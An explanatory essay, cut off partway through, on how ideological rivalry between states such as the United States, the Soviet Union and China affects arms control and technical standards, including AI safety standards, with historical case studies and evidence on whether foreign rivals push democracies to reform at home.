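# How ideological rivalry between states affects coordination on technology standards and arms control

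## What ideological rivalry, technical standards and arms control are

Ideological rivalry is lasting competition between states whose governments rest on opposed principles of legitimate rule. The usual example is the Cold War, in which the communist Soviet Union faced the United States and its mostly democratic allies. Each superpower led a bloc of aligned states and regarded the other's system of government as wrong in principle. They still made agreements on nuclear missiles and on routine matters such as the division of the radio spectrum. Scholars of international relations have tried for decades to explain why rivals reach agreements on some subjects but not others. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in this question because most of the leading developers work in the United States or China.

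### Rivalry and ideology

"Ideology" has a fairly narrow meaning in this literature. Haas (2012), in *Ideologies and International Relations*, defines it as leaders' preferences for ordering the political world, meaning the principles they value most and use to justify their claim to rule. Those principles may concern elections or one-party government, markets or planning, religious or secular law. Ideological distance is how far apart two governments are on these principles. Because it describes governments rather than peoples, it can change suddenly when a different faction takes power.

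Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, in *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, define a rivalry as a relationship in which leaders have singled out another state as both a competitor and an enemy that poses some actual or potential military threat. Ideological distance alone therefore doesn't make two states rivals. France and Germany did not meet the second condition after 1955. They still competed, including for leadership of the European Union, but neither feared the other's army. Ordinary trade competition, such as that between two countries' carmakers, doesn't meet it either, because it involves no military threat. A rivalry can last for decades without a war. Colaresi and colleagues describe it as a stream of conflict, broken by periods of cooperation, in which past clashes make even innocuous events look threatening.

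Rivalry over power alone is harder to separate from ideological rivalry, because most real rivalries are mixtures. *Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2010*, a dataset posted by svmiller, covers 197 rivalries and ranks up to three issues for each in order of importance. Ideology is listed in 49 of them, about a quarter, and ranks first in 30. Britain and Russia have a single entry from 1778 to 1956, spanning tsarist and communist rule, with influence as the only issue. For the United States and the Soviet Union, influence ranks first and ideology second. For the United States and China, ideology ranks first from 1949 to 1972, but influence is the only issue listed from 1996, when the rivalry resumes, to 2010, when the data end, even though the Communist Party governed China throughout.

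So two governments can be far apart in principle while quarrelling, at a given moment, about something else. The competition between the United States and China counts as ideological rivalry under the definition given at the start, which requires only that their principles of rule be opposed. How much of the hostility comes from that opposition is disputed. Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the distribution of power, think very little of it does.

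### Arms control and standards

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave arms control its usual definition in 1961. According to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, they defined it as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, or to lower the cost of being prepared for it. Others at the time defined it differently. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), Henry Kissinger made stability between the two sides' retaliatory forces the primary goal, while Robert Bowie included any agreement among several powers to regulate their military capability.

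One example of arms control is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles. But the Schelling–Halperin definition is based on arms control's purpose and does not require anyone to give up a weapon. SALT II, a Soviet–American agreement of 1979, had ceilings so high that the Soviet Union could have deployed 1,200 additional weapons, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War*. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. That count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so limits that rivals accepted freely are rarer.

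A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together or sets a level of quality or safety. Because manufacturers keep to standard dimensions for shipping containers, a crane in Rotterdam can lift a box packed in Shanghai. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical terms, adds that a standard must be a document based on consensus and approved by a recognized body. Under world trade rules, a standard is also voluntary. *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* contrasts it with a technical regulation, which is mandatory, but finds the official definition of a standard too unclear. A government can make a voluntary standard mandatory by writing it into law.

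An AI safety standard is an agreed way to reduce serious harm from AI systems by testing, securing or limiting them. For example, a standard could prescribe a common test of whether a new model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and set a score above which the developer must not release it. Because AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, a standard for it may be closer to arms control than a standard for shipping containers is.

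### Cheating problems and coordination problems

Suppose two hostile states must each decide whether to build a new missile. Each would most like to build while the other holds back. Its second choice is for both to hold back, which saves money and leaves neither behind. Its third is for both to build, and its last is to hold back while the other builds. Each state does better by building whatever the other does, because building gives it an advantage if the other holds back and avoids the worst outcome if the other builds. Both therefore build and get their third choice, although both would have been better off holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately.

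A promise to hold back does not change the ranking, since each side still gains by breaking it. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, concluded that such agreements need ways to detect cheating and secure compliance. Verification is the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. It is unusually hard for weapons because a state can often develop them in secret, and Vaynman points out that failing to match a hidden build-up may leave a state worse off than arming would have. Verification also involves a transparency-security trade-off, because inspection good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets useful in a conflict.

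Cooperation becomes somewhat easier when states face the same choice year after year, because each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Each superpower could leave the other's satellites alone on the understanding that an attack would bring an attack on its own. The threat works only if governments care enough about the future and can detect a violation soon enough to respond.

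In a coordination problem, by contrast, the parties want to avoid the same outcomes but may disagree about how. Stein's 1990 book *Why Nations Cooperate* gives the example of two cars that reach a crossroads together. Neither driver wants to crash or wait indefinitely, but each would prefer to go first. Any rule about who goes first is better than none. A rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens would work but would always favor the same people, while a rule that the car on the right goes first spreads the advantage. Either rule needs little policing, because a driver who ignores it runs into the other car. Stein considers an agreement self-enforcing if breaking it immediately harms the party that breaks it, and the harm comes from the breach itself rather than from later retaliation.

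Most compatibility standards pass that test. A manufacturer that departs from the agreed container size gains nothing by hiding it, because a container is useful only if it fits other people's cranes and ships. Firms and governments fight instead over whose design to adopt in the first place. They have factories, patents and trained engineers tied to their own versions, and the losers have to pay for conversion. Rivalry can intensify this fight by making states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with their rivals. A government may reject a standard that would benefit it if its enemy would benefit more.

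Whether an agreement resembles the missile story or the crossroads depends on whether a party would profit from a breach that nobody noticed. Weapons limits usually resemble the missile story and compatibility standards usually resemble the crossroads, but not all arms control or all standards fit this pattern. The telephone and teleprinter links that rival governments set up for use in a crisis are arms control under the 1961 definition, yet a government would gain little by cheating on them. A limit on factory emissions is a standard, but a firm can save money by pretending to meet it.

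AI safety standards can involve both kinds of problem. If American and Chinese laboratories want to compare test results or warn each other of accidents, they need common terms and a common format. Each would prefer its own version, but neither would gain from secretly using a different one from the other. With a limit on the computing power used to train a model, however, the side that secretly exceeded it might gain a military or commercial lead. A single agreement can involve both problems. Two governments might bargain over the design of a safety test, and afterwards each might be tempted to let its own companies skip the test when it delayed an important release.

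Fearon thinks this mixture is the normal case, and that sorting issues into one type or the other has misled people. There are always many ways to write a treaty, so states must first bargain over which version to adopt and then enforce it. In Fearon's model, two states each hold out for the version they prefer, and both suffer from the lack of an agreement until one gives in. They then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma over compliance. Enforcement is easier when governments value the future highly, when they detect violations quickly, when a cheat gains little before the other side responds, and when a return to open competition would hurt. But valuing the future highly also gives each side reason to hold out longer, because getting its preferred version is worth more if the deal will last. When both versions are enforceable and neither side yields at once, halving the rate at which the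 two governments discount the future doubles the expected delay before they agree.

The same model implies that the historical record can mislead readers about why agreements fail. Governments have no reason to negotiate seriously over a treaty they expect to be unenforceable, so the serious talks that historians can study come mostly from cases where enforcement looked manageable. Disputes over terms will therefore seem to be the main obstacle to agreement, even if fear of cheating kept many more treaties from being negotiated at all.

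The prisoner's dilemma assumes that both states would be better off if both held back. A more pessimistic objection is that this assumption fails if each state cares only about being ahead of the other, because one's gain is then the other's loss and there is no bargain for inspectors to protect. In the 1990 book, Stein came to doubt that arms races were prisoner's dilemmas, and thought negotiation could settle one only if a state was prepared to accept a somewhat inferior position. This seems too strong as a general rule, because even bitter enemies share an interest in avoiding nuclear war and bankruptcy, but it may still be true of races over particular weapons at particular times.

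### The Cold War in dates

Historians often date the Cold War from 1947, when President Truman promised American support to countries resisting communism. A year earlier, the United States had proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb and showed no interest. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948–49 and tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the year the NATO alliance was founded. The Korean War followed in 1950–53. In 1955 the Soviet Union and its allies formed the Warsaw Pact as a counterpart to NATO, and Moscow first proposed a separate ban on nuclear tests. The two sides did not agree on a ban until 1963, a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it still allowed underground tests. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed talks on long-range missiles, which produced the SALT I agreements in 1972. The two sides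 signed SALT II in 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in 1985, and the two sides signed the INF Treaty in 1987. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989. In 1991 the two sides signed START I, which cut long-range weapons, months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

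### Two opposed expectations about democracies

Agreements between blocs also depend on how rivalry affects each bloc internally. An American president needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and a technical standard is of little use if allies refuse to adopt it. There are two opposing expectations about these internal effects.

The hopeful view is that a rival bloc pushes democracies to reform and to ally. A government that presents itself as the free alternative has a motive to end abuses that its enemy can publicize. A visible danger also gives parties a reason to put aside some of their quarrels, and gives countries with similar institutions a reason to pool their strength. The claim that a foreign threat reduces division within a country is called the external threat hypothesis. Haas's work lends some support to the claim about alliances, since Haas judges that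 trust and cooperation have been more impressive and lasting among liberal states than among any other ideological group.

The other expectation is that a rival bloc divides democracies and weakens their institutions. An ideological enemy, unlike an ordinary one, may have sympathizers at home, and Haas argues that leaders' fear of subversion tends to turn a contest between states into a struggle for power within them. Political opponents start to look like traitors, people defend emergency powers and loyalty tests, and dissent becomes risky. The result may be affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement over policy. Ideological rivalry can also hinder alliances. In the 1930s the French prime minister Léon Blum complained that fear of communism was neutralizing the fear of Germany and obstructing a pact with the Soviet Union that France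 badly needed.

Both expectations could be right about different outcomes. A threat might bring the parties together on military spending while narrowing what people could safely say, or strengthen an alliance while its members grew more divided at home. Researchers therefore have to assess each outcome separately. They also have to distinguish the effect of the rival's ideology from that of its military power, since an equally well-armed enemy with a familiar form of government might have produced the same reforms and suspicions.

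## Whether ideological difference itself makes states enemies

The effect of a rival's ideology is hard to separate from that of its military power because the two usually occur together. The Soviet Union was communist and also the strongest military power in Europe, so either fact could explain American hostility. In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005), Mark Haas argues that the greater the ideological distance between two governments, the more each will see the other as a danger, whatever the balance of power between them. He applies this argument to five historical cases.

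### How ideological distance could create fear

Haas's explanation starts with governments' fear of subversion at home. A foreign state that flourishes under a rival ideology gives a government's own citizens a model, and may also give them money and weapons. Even a state with a modest army can pose this danger, because it doesn't depend on invasion. Haas (2012), in *Review Essay on John M. Owen*, gives the example of the Russian tsars, who for years resisted an alliance with republican France, despite strong military reasons for one, because they feared what contact with a republic would do to Russian society.

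Leaders of ideologically opposed states also tend to expect that they will clash sooner or later. Maxim Litvinov, a former Soviet foreign minister, told an interviewer in 1946 that the root cause of the confrontation with the United States was the prevailing Soviet belief that conflict between communist and capitalist countries was inevitable. A government that believes this will arm for the conflict, and its rival will see the arming as proof of hostility.

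Such expectations distort how leaders read signals. A government that is sure its rival is hostile will treat a concession as a trick or a pause. Haas notes that leaders often expect even current cooperation with an ideological enemy to be temporary. In March 1939, the month Germany occupied Prague, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had "the most profound distrust of Russia" and that its motives had little to do with liberty. That spring he threatened to resign rather than sign an alliance with Moscow.

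Chamberlain might have had other reasons, including doubts about the Soviet army. A better test compares factions within one country at one time, because they face the same foreign armies and geography. If power alone determined who looked threatening, the factions should roughly agree. Haas finds that they often disagree sharply, and that a faction tends to be less hostile to foreigners whose principles resemble its own. Before 1914, an influential group in Russian policymaking wanted to side with Germany, a fellow conservative monarchy, against liberal Britain and France. Such disagreements are probably Haas's best evidence, but they aren't decisive, because a faction may also favor a foreign state in the hope of getting help in a domestic struggle, or because its supporters trade there.

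Haas argues that ideological enemies can cooperate but need stronger reasons than other states to do so, and that their alliances tend to form late or break up early.

### Waves of forced regime change

A government that believes a neighbor is hostile because of its principles has a motive to change those principles. Owen's *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2011) examines more than 200 cases over five centuries in which one state used force to alter or preserve another's form of government. Most fall into three periods, although there were also many wars between those periods. From the 1520s to the 1680s, European rulers imposed Catholic, Lutheran or Calvinist regimes. From the 1760s to the 1850s, the choice was between republics, absolute monarchies and constitutional monarchies, and from the 1910s to the 1980s, it was between communism, fascism and liberal democracy.

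Owen attributes the clustering to ideological polarization, in which people across many countries sort themselves into camps that cooperate internally and exclude one another. Networks of believers, such as the Jesuits or the Socialist International, spread the conflict across borders when a revolution or a great war gives them the opportunity. When regimes are secure and no great war is under way, different kinds of government can coexist fairly calmly. An ideological contest fades when states with one system clearly outperform the others in wealth and power.

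Haas accepts most of Owen's argument but thinks it underestimates ideology in the calmer periods. Owen treats the half-century after 1860 as largely non-ideological, because Britain's reforming constitutional monarchy had become the model to imitate. Britain was confident, but the Russian tsars could see that the trend was against them. A government that fears subversion may therefore see a rivalry as ideological when its rival hardly does.

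The 200 cases show that governments sacrifice lives and money to shape how other states are governed, most often when they feel unsafe. It is less clear that ideology caused the hostility. Britain made the destruction of "Prussian militarism" a war aim in 1914 only after the fighting had begun. Imposing a regime is also a way to gain control. Stalin told a Yugoslav communist in 1945 that whoever occupied a territory would impose his own social system on it, as far as his army could reach. In *The Ideas-Power Nexus*, Owen accepts that the motives are entangled: when the United States promotes democracy, it also extends its own power, intentionally or not, and the governments that differ most from it have the most reason to resist.

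### The realist reply

Kenneth Waltz, the most influential modern realist, held that the important fact about world politics is that no authority stands above states to protect them. In his view, each state must protect itself, so it watches any state strong enough to hurt it. A state's form of government matters much less. After the Soviet collapse, some scholars called this view obsolete. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz agreed that a theory lapses when the conditions it assumes have changed, but denied that these conditions had changed, since even a world with more democracies still had no government above states.

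Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) argues that states ally against threats, which don't always come from the most powerful state. How threatening a state looks depends on its total strength, its distance, its ability to attack, and what others think it intends. Distance helps explain why Western Europe sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, against the Soviet Union, whose army was much closer. Walt concludes that ideology is a weaker motive for alliance than threat, and that many alliances that look ideological are really responses to a threat.

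The weak point in this answer is the last item on Walt's list, intentions. If leaders judge intentions partly by ideology, as Haas maintains, then Walt's explanation depends partly on ideology too. *Beyond Power Politics*, an article on ideology and threat perception, cites Michael Barnett's opposite criticism, that balance-of-threat theories mostly reduce threat to power. Haas, reviewing Owen, asked how strong the incentives of power must be before they override ideology, and admitted that he had struggled with the question. Without such a threshold, a defender of either theory can explain almost any case after the fact.

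### The Sino-Soviet split

China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance in 1950, a year after the Chinese communists won their civil war. Soviet aid was enormous and in some respects exceeded what the United States gave its allies. According to Haas, internal documents show that ideological affinity was a key reason for this aid. Yet the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969.

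Realists regard the split in the communist bloc as one of their theory's clearest successes. *Neorealism and World Politics* suggests that American officials in the 1950s were too ready to see the world in ideological terms, and that they could have used balance-of-power theory to see that a split was likely. Some did expect one. Walt recounts that the diplomat George Kennan thought the bloc was prone to rifts, while his opponents in the Truman administration thought only military pressure would work against it.

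But power and geography don't explain the timing or bitterness of the Sino-Soviet split very well. The United States was still the stronger superpower and had bases and allies along China's coast, so breaking with Moscow left China facing both superpowers at once, which is hard to explain as balancing. The two parties also disagreed about doctrine, including whether war with the capitalist countries was avoidable and who had the right to say what communism required. This fits Walt's own finding that certain ideologies are highly divisive. When two governments claim authority from the same doctrine but interpret it differently, each challenges the other's claim to rule. Democracies don't have this problem because each government gets its authority from its own voters.

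The Sino-Soviet split did not at first make China or the Soviet Union easier for Washington to deal with. In *Worse than a Monolith*, the political scientist Thomas Christensen argued that competition for leadership of the communist movement made both more eager to support revolutions abroad. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable Reviews, Vol. III, No. 11* (2012) thought Christensen gave too little weight to domestic politics and ideology. One of them, Chen Jian, wanted more about how Mao used the 1958 Taiwan crisis to mobilize people at home.

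The Sino-Soviet split shows that a shared official creed doesn't guarantee friendship. Whether it also counts against Haas's prediction that ideologically close states are less hostile to each other depends on how one measures ideological distance. The prediction failed if the measure is the label "communist", which both states shared. It may survive if the measure is what the two leaderships actually believed in 1960, because their beliefs had diverged by then. But this defense works only if the beliefs diverged before the quarrel began, since allies who fall out for other reasons can always find doctrinal differences.

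### The American opening to China

After the Sino-Soviet border fighting of 1969, Chen Yi, a senior Chinese marshal, proposed high-level talks with the United States without first demanding the return of Taiwan. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. Neither government had moved toward the other's principles. China was still in the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies of communism, and Chinese officials kept calling the United States an enemy while preparing for Nixon's visit.

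The United States and China shared a fear of the Soviet Union. *Strange Bedfellows*, an article on how the United States bargains with such partners, defines an "alliance of convenience" as security cooperation that ideological and geopolitical adversaries begin because of an overriding threat from a third party. The American–Chinese alignment had no treaty but otherwise fits this definition closely. It is very hard to reconcile with any theory in which ideological distance determines which states align.

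Haas's *Frenemies*, a later book about alliances between ideological enemies, puts more weight on the years after the 1972 summit. Nixon and Mao revived trade, travel and scientific exchange (Association for Asian Studies, *The Nixon-Mao Summit*), but the United States and China did not establish full diplomatic relations until 1979. Haas treats those seven years as a delay in forming an alliance against a danger both already recognized. In this account, a shared threat pushes such partners together while ideology pulls them apart. *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (Haas 2021) identifies two factors that help determine which effect is stronger. The first is how vulnerable each regime is to ideological change at home, since a government that feels secure can more easily accept a partner whose principles it hates. The second is the nature of the ideological differences among the states involved.

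Some evidence from Beijing supports the view that ideological difference itself makes states enemies. In November 1973, just after a cordial three-hour meeting with Kissinger, Mao ordered the Politburo to attack Prime Minister Zhou Enlai for "rightist capitulationism" toward the United States. A Chinese leader could still be punished for dealing with the ideological enemy. But ChinaFile's *Mission to Mao* interprets the episode mainly as Mao reminding Zhou who was in charge, and Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, used it to attack Zhou, who stood in the way of her ambitions.

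Taiwan was the main disagreement throughout, and that dispute is about territory as well as systems of government. Nixon's resignation in 1974 and Mao's death in 1976 also slowed normalization. The US opening to China refutes the strong claim that ideological enemies can't align. The seven-year delay fits the weaker claim that ideology makes them align late and incompletely, but the Taiwan dispute and the changes in leadership could also explain it.

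### Gorbachev's reforms

In a secret 1983 directive, the Reagan administration attributed Soviet aggressiveness to the country's internal system and made a more pluralist Soviet Union a goal of American policy. Reagan had also warned that Americans could not assume Soviet ideology would change, but after 1985 it did. Gorbachev allowed open criticism of the government, gave up the idea that foreign policy was a struggle between classes, and prepared partly competitive elections. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said the phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era.

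In 1988 the Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, since the 1987 INF Treaty had removed only a small share. It was also as close to Western Europe as before. Fear of the Soviet Union had fallen much faster than its military power, which fits Haas's argument but not a theory based on power alone.

Realists have two replies. One is that Gorbachev changed Soviet behavior as well as Soviet principles. He began to withdraw from Afghanistan in May 1988 and that December announced a cut of half a million troops. Western leaders may have been responding to these actions, which is how Walt's "perceived intentions" are supposed to work. The other is that the Soviet Union weakened first, and its economic failure produced both the reforms and the concessions. Owen describes a steep Soviet decline relative to the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and thinks it contributed greatly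 to the disappearance of communism as an international movement.

Economic decline doesn't always lead a government to liberalize, though. North Korea's economy did far worse in the 1990s than the Soviet economy had, and its government did not liberalize. The Soviet case is good evidence that a change of principles can reduce fear before a rival disarms, but it can't show how much of the reduction came from that change, because decline, reform and concessions all happened within a few years.

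### Whether the rivalry between the United States and China is ideological

The same problem arises with China, and scholars and officials have argued for years about what that rivalry is over. Colby and Kaplan (2020) observed in *The Ideology Delusion* that many Americans saw China as a threat above all because it was an oppressive one-party state. They quoted a 2019 warning by Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, both later senior officials under President Biden, that China might prove a stronger ideological challenge than the Soviet Union because its mix of capitalism, authoritarian rule and digital surveillance could be more attractive than Marxism.

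Elbridge Colby and Robert Kaplan rejected the idea that ideological difference itself makes states enemies. In an interview in Carnegie Council's *The Strategy of Denial* (2022), Colby agreed that America's core interest is to prevent any other state from dominating a key region. By that reasoning, a democratic China of the same size and with the same ambitions in Asia would also be a problem.

Hudson Institute's *American Values and Interests in Strategic Competition* quotes Aaron Friedberg and Hal Brands on how Chinese leaders see the United States. Friedberg argues that the Chinese Communist Party, because it is Leninist, believes that the United States is hostile by nature and wants to transform China's regime. Brands adds that Chinese leaders worry, with some reason, that American leaders will never regard them as fully legitimate. The United States troubles them because it is a democracy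 as well as because it is powerful.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Colby and Kaplan ask what makes China dangerous to the United States, while Brands and Friedberg ask what makes Chinese leaders afraid. Colby and Kaplan concede that some of China's Marxist-Leninist elite may think ideology is the root of the rivalry, which weakens their argument more than they suggest. In Haas's theory, leaders' beliefs drive hostility, so a party that expects subversion will act on that expectation whether or not Washington plans any. This would be the lopsided kind of ideological rivalry that Haas described in the case of tsarist Russia.

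A third group thinks China is defensive about ideology and doesn't try to spread it. Jessica Chen Weiss argued in 2019 that Beijing was making the world safer for autocracy without trying to export its system. Christensen wrote in 2021 that there would be no new cold war, partly because the United States and China were not fighting a global ideological struggle for other countries' loyalty. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, is much more alarmed about China and considers the present more dangerous than the Cold War (*The Perils of Isolationism*, 2024). She still agrees that ideology plays a different role now than it did then, when Moscow required its Eastern European allies to copy the Soviet system.

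*Haas on Ideology, Alliances in the Indo-Pacific* (Staniland 2022) points to an article in which Haas argues that the ideologies of the region's regimes will shape its alliances. Vietnam is a partial test of this argument, which implies that a communist state should lean toward China. Vietnam has long quarrelled with China over the South China Sea, and in 2023 it raised relations with the United States to its highest diplomatic level. However, it has not become an American ally, and its leaders still worry about American support for democracy. Vietnam seems to fear China because of geography, but ideology may limit how closely it will work with the United States.

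Change over time is harder to explain by ideology. Under the same ruling party, China's relations with the United States have gone from war in Korea to near-alliance, then to close trade and back to rivalry. If the ideological distance between the two countries stayed constant, it can't explain these shifts. Haas could answer that Deng Xiaoping's market reforms narrowed the distance and Xi Jinping's concentration of power widened it again. That is plausible, but China's economy and navy grew enormously over the same decades, so a realist would have predicted roughly the same recent hostility.

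Writers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly emphasized power over ideology. Bellin's *Comity, Rivalry, and the Real Drivers of War* (2025) draws on the First World War to argue against reducing the tension to ideological differences, since anxiety about rising and declining powers can itself drive states toward war. *Elbridge Colby and the Reordering of the Indo-Pacific* (2026) interprets the 2026 National Defense Strategy, issued the year after Colby became the Pentagon's head of policy, as settling a decade-long argument about American power and its limits. ICWA's *The ping heard round the world* (2026) describes President Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, when he brought a planeload of business leaders and wanted a deal. Nixon had already shown that an American president could set ideology aside, as Trump did for two days, but the trip provides little evidence of what Chinese leaders fear.

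The dispute matters because the two diagnoses call for different policies. Colby and Kaplan want the United States to follow President Eisenhower, who was tough on the Soviet Union but chose his confrontations. They blame the more sweeping approach of NSC-68, a 1950 government strategy paper, for helping to draw the country into Vietnam. In *The Revenge of Ideology*, a 2020 debate with Marlowe and Preble, Zack Cooper replied that keeping ideology out of the competition would be difficult in practice. Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher went further in a 2024 exchange covered in ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, arguing that the United States should try to win the competition, not merely manage it.

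Haas's work identifies a danger in trying to end a rivalry by changing the other side's regime, which Haas calls an ideological security dilemma. Converting a rival might make both countries safer in the long run, but the attempt threatens the rival's current leaders, who would have to sign any agreement. The work doesn't support the conclusion, which some people draw from the idea that ideological difference makes states enemies, that opposed worldviews rule out arms control altogether.

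## Whether a rival abroad pushes democracies to reform at home

A democracy facing a rival bloc may reform because abuses at home damage its reputation abroad, because it fears that discontented citizens will follow the rival's example, or because it needs healthy, educated people and good science to compete. These motives favor different reforms. A government that worries about its reputation wants changes that foreigners will notice. One that fears revolution has to satisfy whoever might revolt, and one that is short of engineers will pay to train them. Governments can also respond without reforming, for instance by silencing critics or jailing radicals.

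### Reputation abroad

The best-documented case is racial segregation in the United States. In December 1952 the Justice Department filed the *Amicus Curiae Brief for Brown v. Bd. of Education*, an outside statement supporting Black families who were challenging segregated public schools. The department asked the Supreme Court to view discrimination as part of a world struggle between freedom and tyranny, and wrote that it "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". In Washington, hotels and restaurants often turned away dark-skinned foreign officials until they showed that they weren't American. The department also quoted a letter in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson wrote that the damage to foreign relations had grown steadily for six years and that Soviet spokesmen regularly raised the subject at the United Nations and on the radio.

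Dudziak (1988), in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, used State Department records to trace how foreign opinion affected American policy. Newspapers around the world reported on segregation and on insults to visiting diplomats, and Soviet propagandists repeated the stories. This made it harder for American officials to promote democracy in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The State Department came to regard segregation as a serious foreign policy problem, and the Truman administration made that argument to the Supreme Court in a series of briefs.

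The legal scholar Derrick Bell argued in 1980 that the Court would never have decided Brown as it did unless ending segregation had also served white Americans' interests, including those abroad. Dudziak thinks the records support Bell's general argument, but claims only that foreign policy was one critical factor, alongside moral conviction, pressure from Black Americans and Truman's need for Black votes.

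This evidence is stronger on the administration's motives than on the Court's. The justices did not mention foreign relations in their Brown opinion of May 1954. Black plaintiffs had been winning cases over unequal education since 1938, before the Cold War began, so the Court might well have ruled against segregation without the Cold War, perhaps some years later.

A government that reforms to protect its reputation may stop once its image improves. Dudziak points out that the Brown ruling improved the American image whether or not schools actually desegregated. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used soldiers to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent federal troops to escort them in, and told Americans that the country's enemies were gloating over the incident. Dudziak (1997), in *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs*, concludes that the equality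 achieved there was more formal than real, but that this was enough for foreign policy. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg later calculated that in the 1963–64 school year only about one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. Integration sped up after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools. Mass protest at home did much more than diplomacy to bring about that law, although foreign newspapers also covered the protests extensively.

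The State Department sometimes protected the country's image by keeping critics at home. In 1950 it revoked the passport of the Black singer Paul Robeson, who had condemned American racism while in Europe. He could not travel abroad freely again until 1958.

### Fear of revolution at home

The Bolshevik Revolution of 1917 gave governments elsewhere a reason to fear their own workers. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) argue that this fear led political and business elites to concede shorter working hours and social insurance. They emphasize the role of the Comintern, the international organization of revolutionary parties that Moscow founded in 1919. It gave radicals abroad money and contacts, and elites could see from its membership which labor movements to worry about.

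Their main case is Norway, where the Labor Party joined the Comintern. Norwegian workers had demanded an eight-hour day for decades, and parliament passed it unanimously in 1919. When Norway introduced old-age pensions in 1923, the Conservative minister Odd Klingenberg denied that they had anything to do with socialism and described them as a way of preserving society. Norway had stayed neutral in the First World War, so the usual explanation that governments owed reforms to the men they had sent to fight doesn't apply. The timing also fits, since elites dropped their promise to socialize industry once fear of revolution faded in 1923–24, though they kept the eight-hour day.

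Rasmussen and Knutsen compared 87 countries in 1919. Trotsky had invited radical groups from some countries that January to help found the Comintern, and they treat an invitation as a sign that revolution looked credible there. The legal working week for factory workers was about 11 hours shorter in invited countries, against an overall average of 66 hours. They found almost the same difference when they followed 105 countries up to 1925 and adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all of them in a given year. The effect disappeared when they repeated the analysis as if the invitations had gone out in earlier years, such as 1909 or 1916.

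The estimated effect of eleven hours a week is very large, and it probably overstates the change in hours people actually worked. The calculation assigns 72 hours to every country without a legal limit, so a country that passed its first 48-hour law appears to cut 24 hours, whatever hours its factories had been working. In another test, which doesn't depend on this assumption, invited countries were about 40 percentage points more likely to pass a law reducing hours in 1919. A more serious problem is that the gap between invited and uninvited countries had already grown from three hours to six in 1917, before Trotsky invited anyone. That could still reflect fear of the revolution itself, but it makes the Comintern's contribution harder to isolate. Outside Europe, the effect is not statistically significant in the stricter tests.

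The reforms lasted after the fear of revolution had faded. The gap between invited and other countries was about 12 hours in 1919 and still three to five hours in 1989. It shrank because the other countries caught up, which suggests that fear of revolution brought forward changes that most countries would have made eventually. The gap may have persisted partly because the Comintern left behind communist parties, which kept up the pressure after elites had stopped worrying about revolution.

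Some governments mostly chose repression. In the United States, federal agents arrested thousands of suspected radicals in 1919–20, and Congress passed no general eight-hour law. Rasmussen and Knutsen suspected that autocracies would rely more on repression than democracies, but their preliminary tests did not clearly support this. They suggest that repression may be easier than reform where unions are too weak to retaliate, or where a federal system makes national social programs hard to enact.

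The historian Eric Hobsbawm extended the argument to the Cold War, writing in 1990 that Stalin had been "good for the common people in the West". Obinger and Schmitt (2011), in *Guns and Butter?*, first tested this idea statistically, using data on 16 Western European and five communist countries from 1961 to 1989. They examined whether a country raised social spending faster after the opposing bloc had done so, controlling for the country's economic growth, wealth, employment and elderly population. When average social spending in the opposing bloc rose by one percentage point of GDP, a country's own social spending rose by about 0.28 points the following year.

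For the Western countries alone, the estimate falls to 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is large only in the 1970s, at 0.76, and it is negative, though not significantly so, in the 1960s, when the Berlin Wall went up and the superpowers nearly fought over Cuba. Countries near the Iron Curtain did not respond more strongly, nor did those with large communist parties, though one would expect both to do so if fear of revolution drove the spending. Obinger and Schmitt's result held after they accounted for the oil crises, but many things pushed up social spending across Europe in the 1970s. Their case histories are most convincing for the East. After unrest in Poland in the early 1970s, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, urged the Polish government to win support by modernizing social policy. A communist government that could not offer free elections probably had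 more need to buy loyalty than a democracy did.

### The need for people and science

Rulers who expect to compete with other states have reason to want a capable population even if they don't fear revolt. At the start of the twentieth century, British policymakers worried that falling birth rates and high infant mortality would weaken the empire, and introduced measures to improve children's health. During the Cold War, the shortage that most alarmed American politicians was of scientists and engineers.

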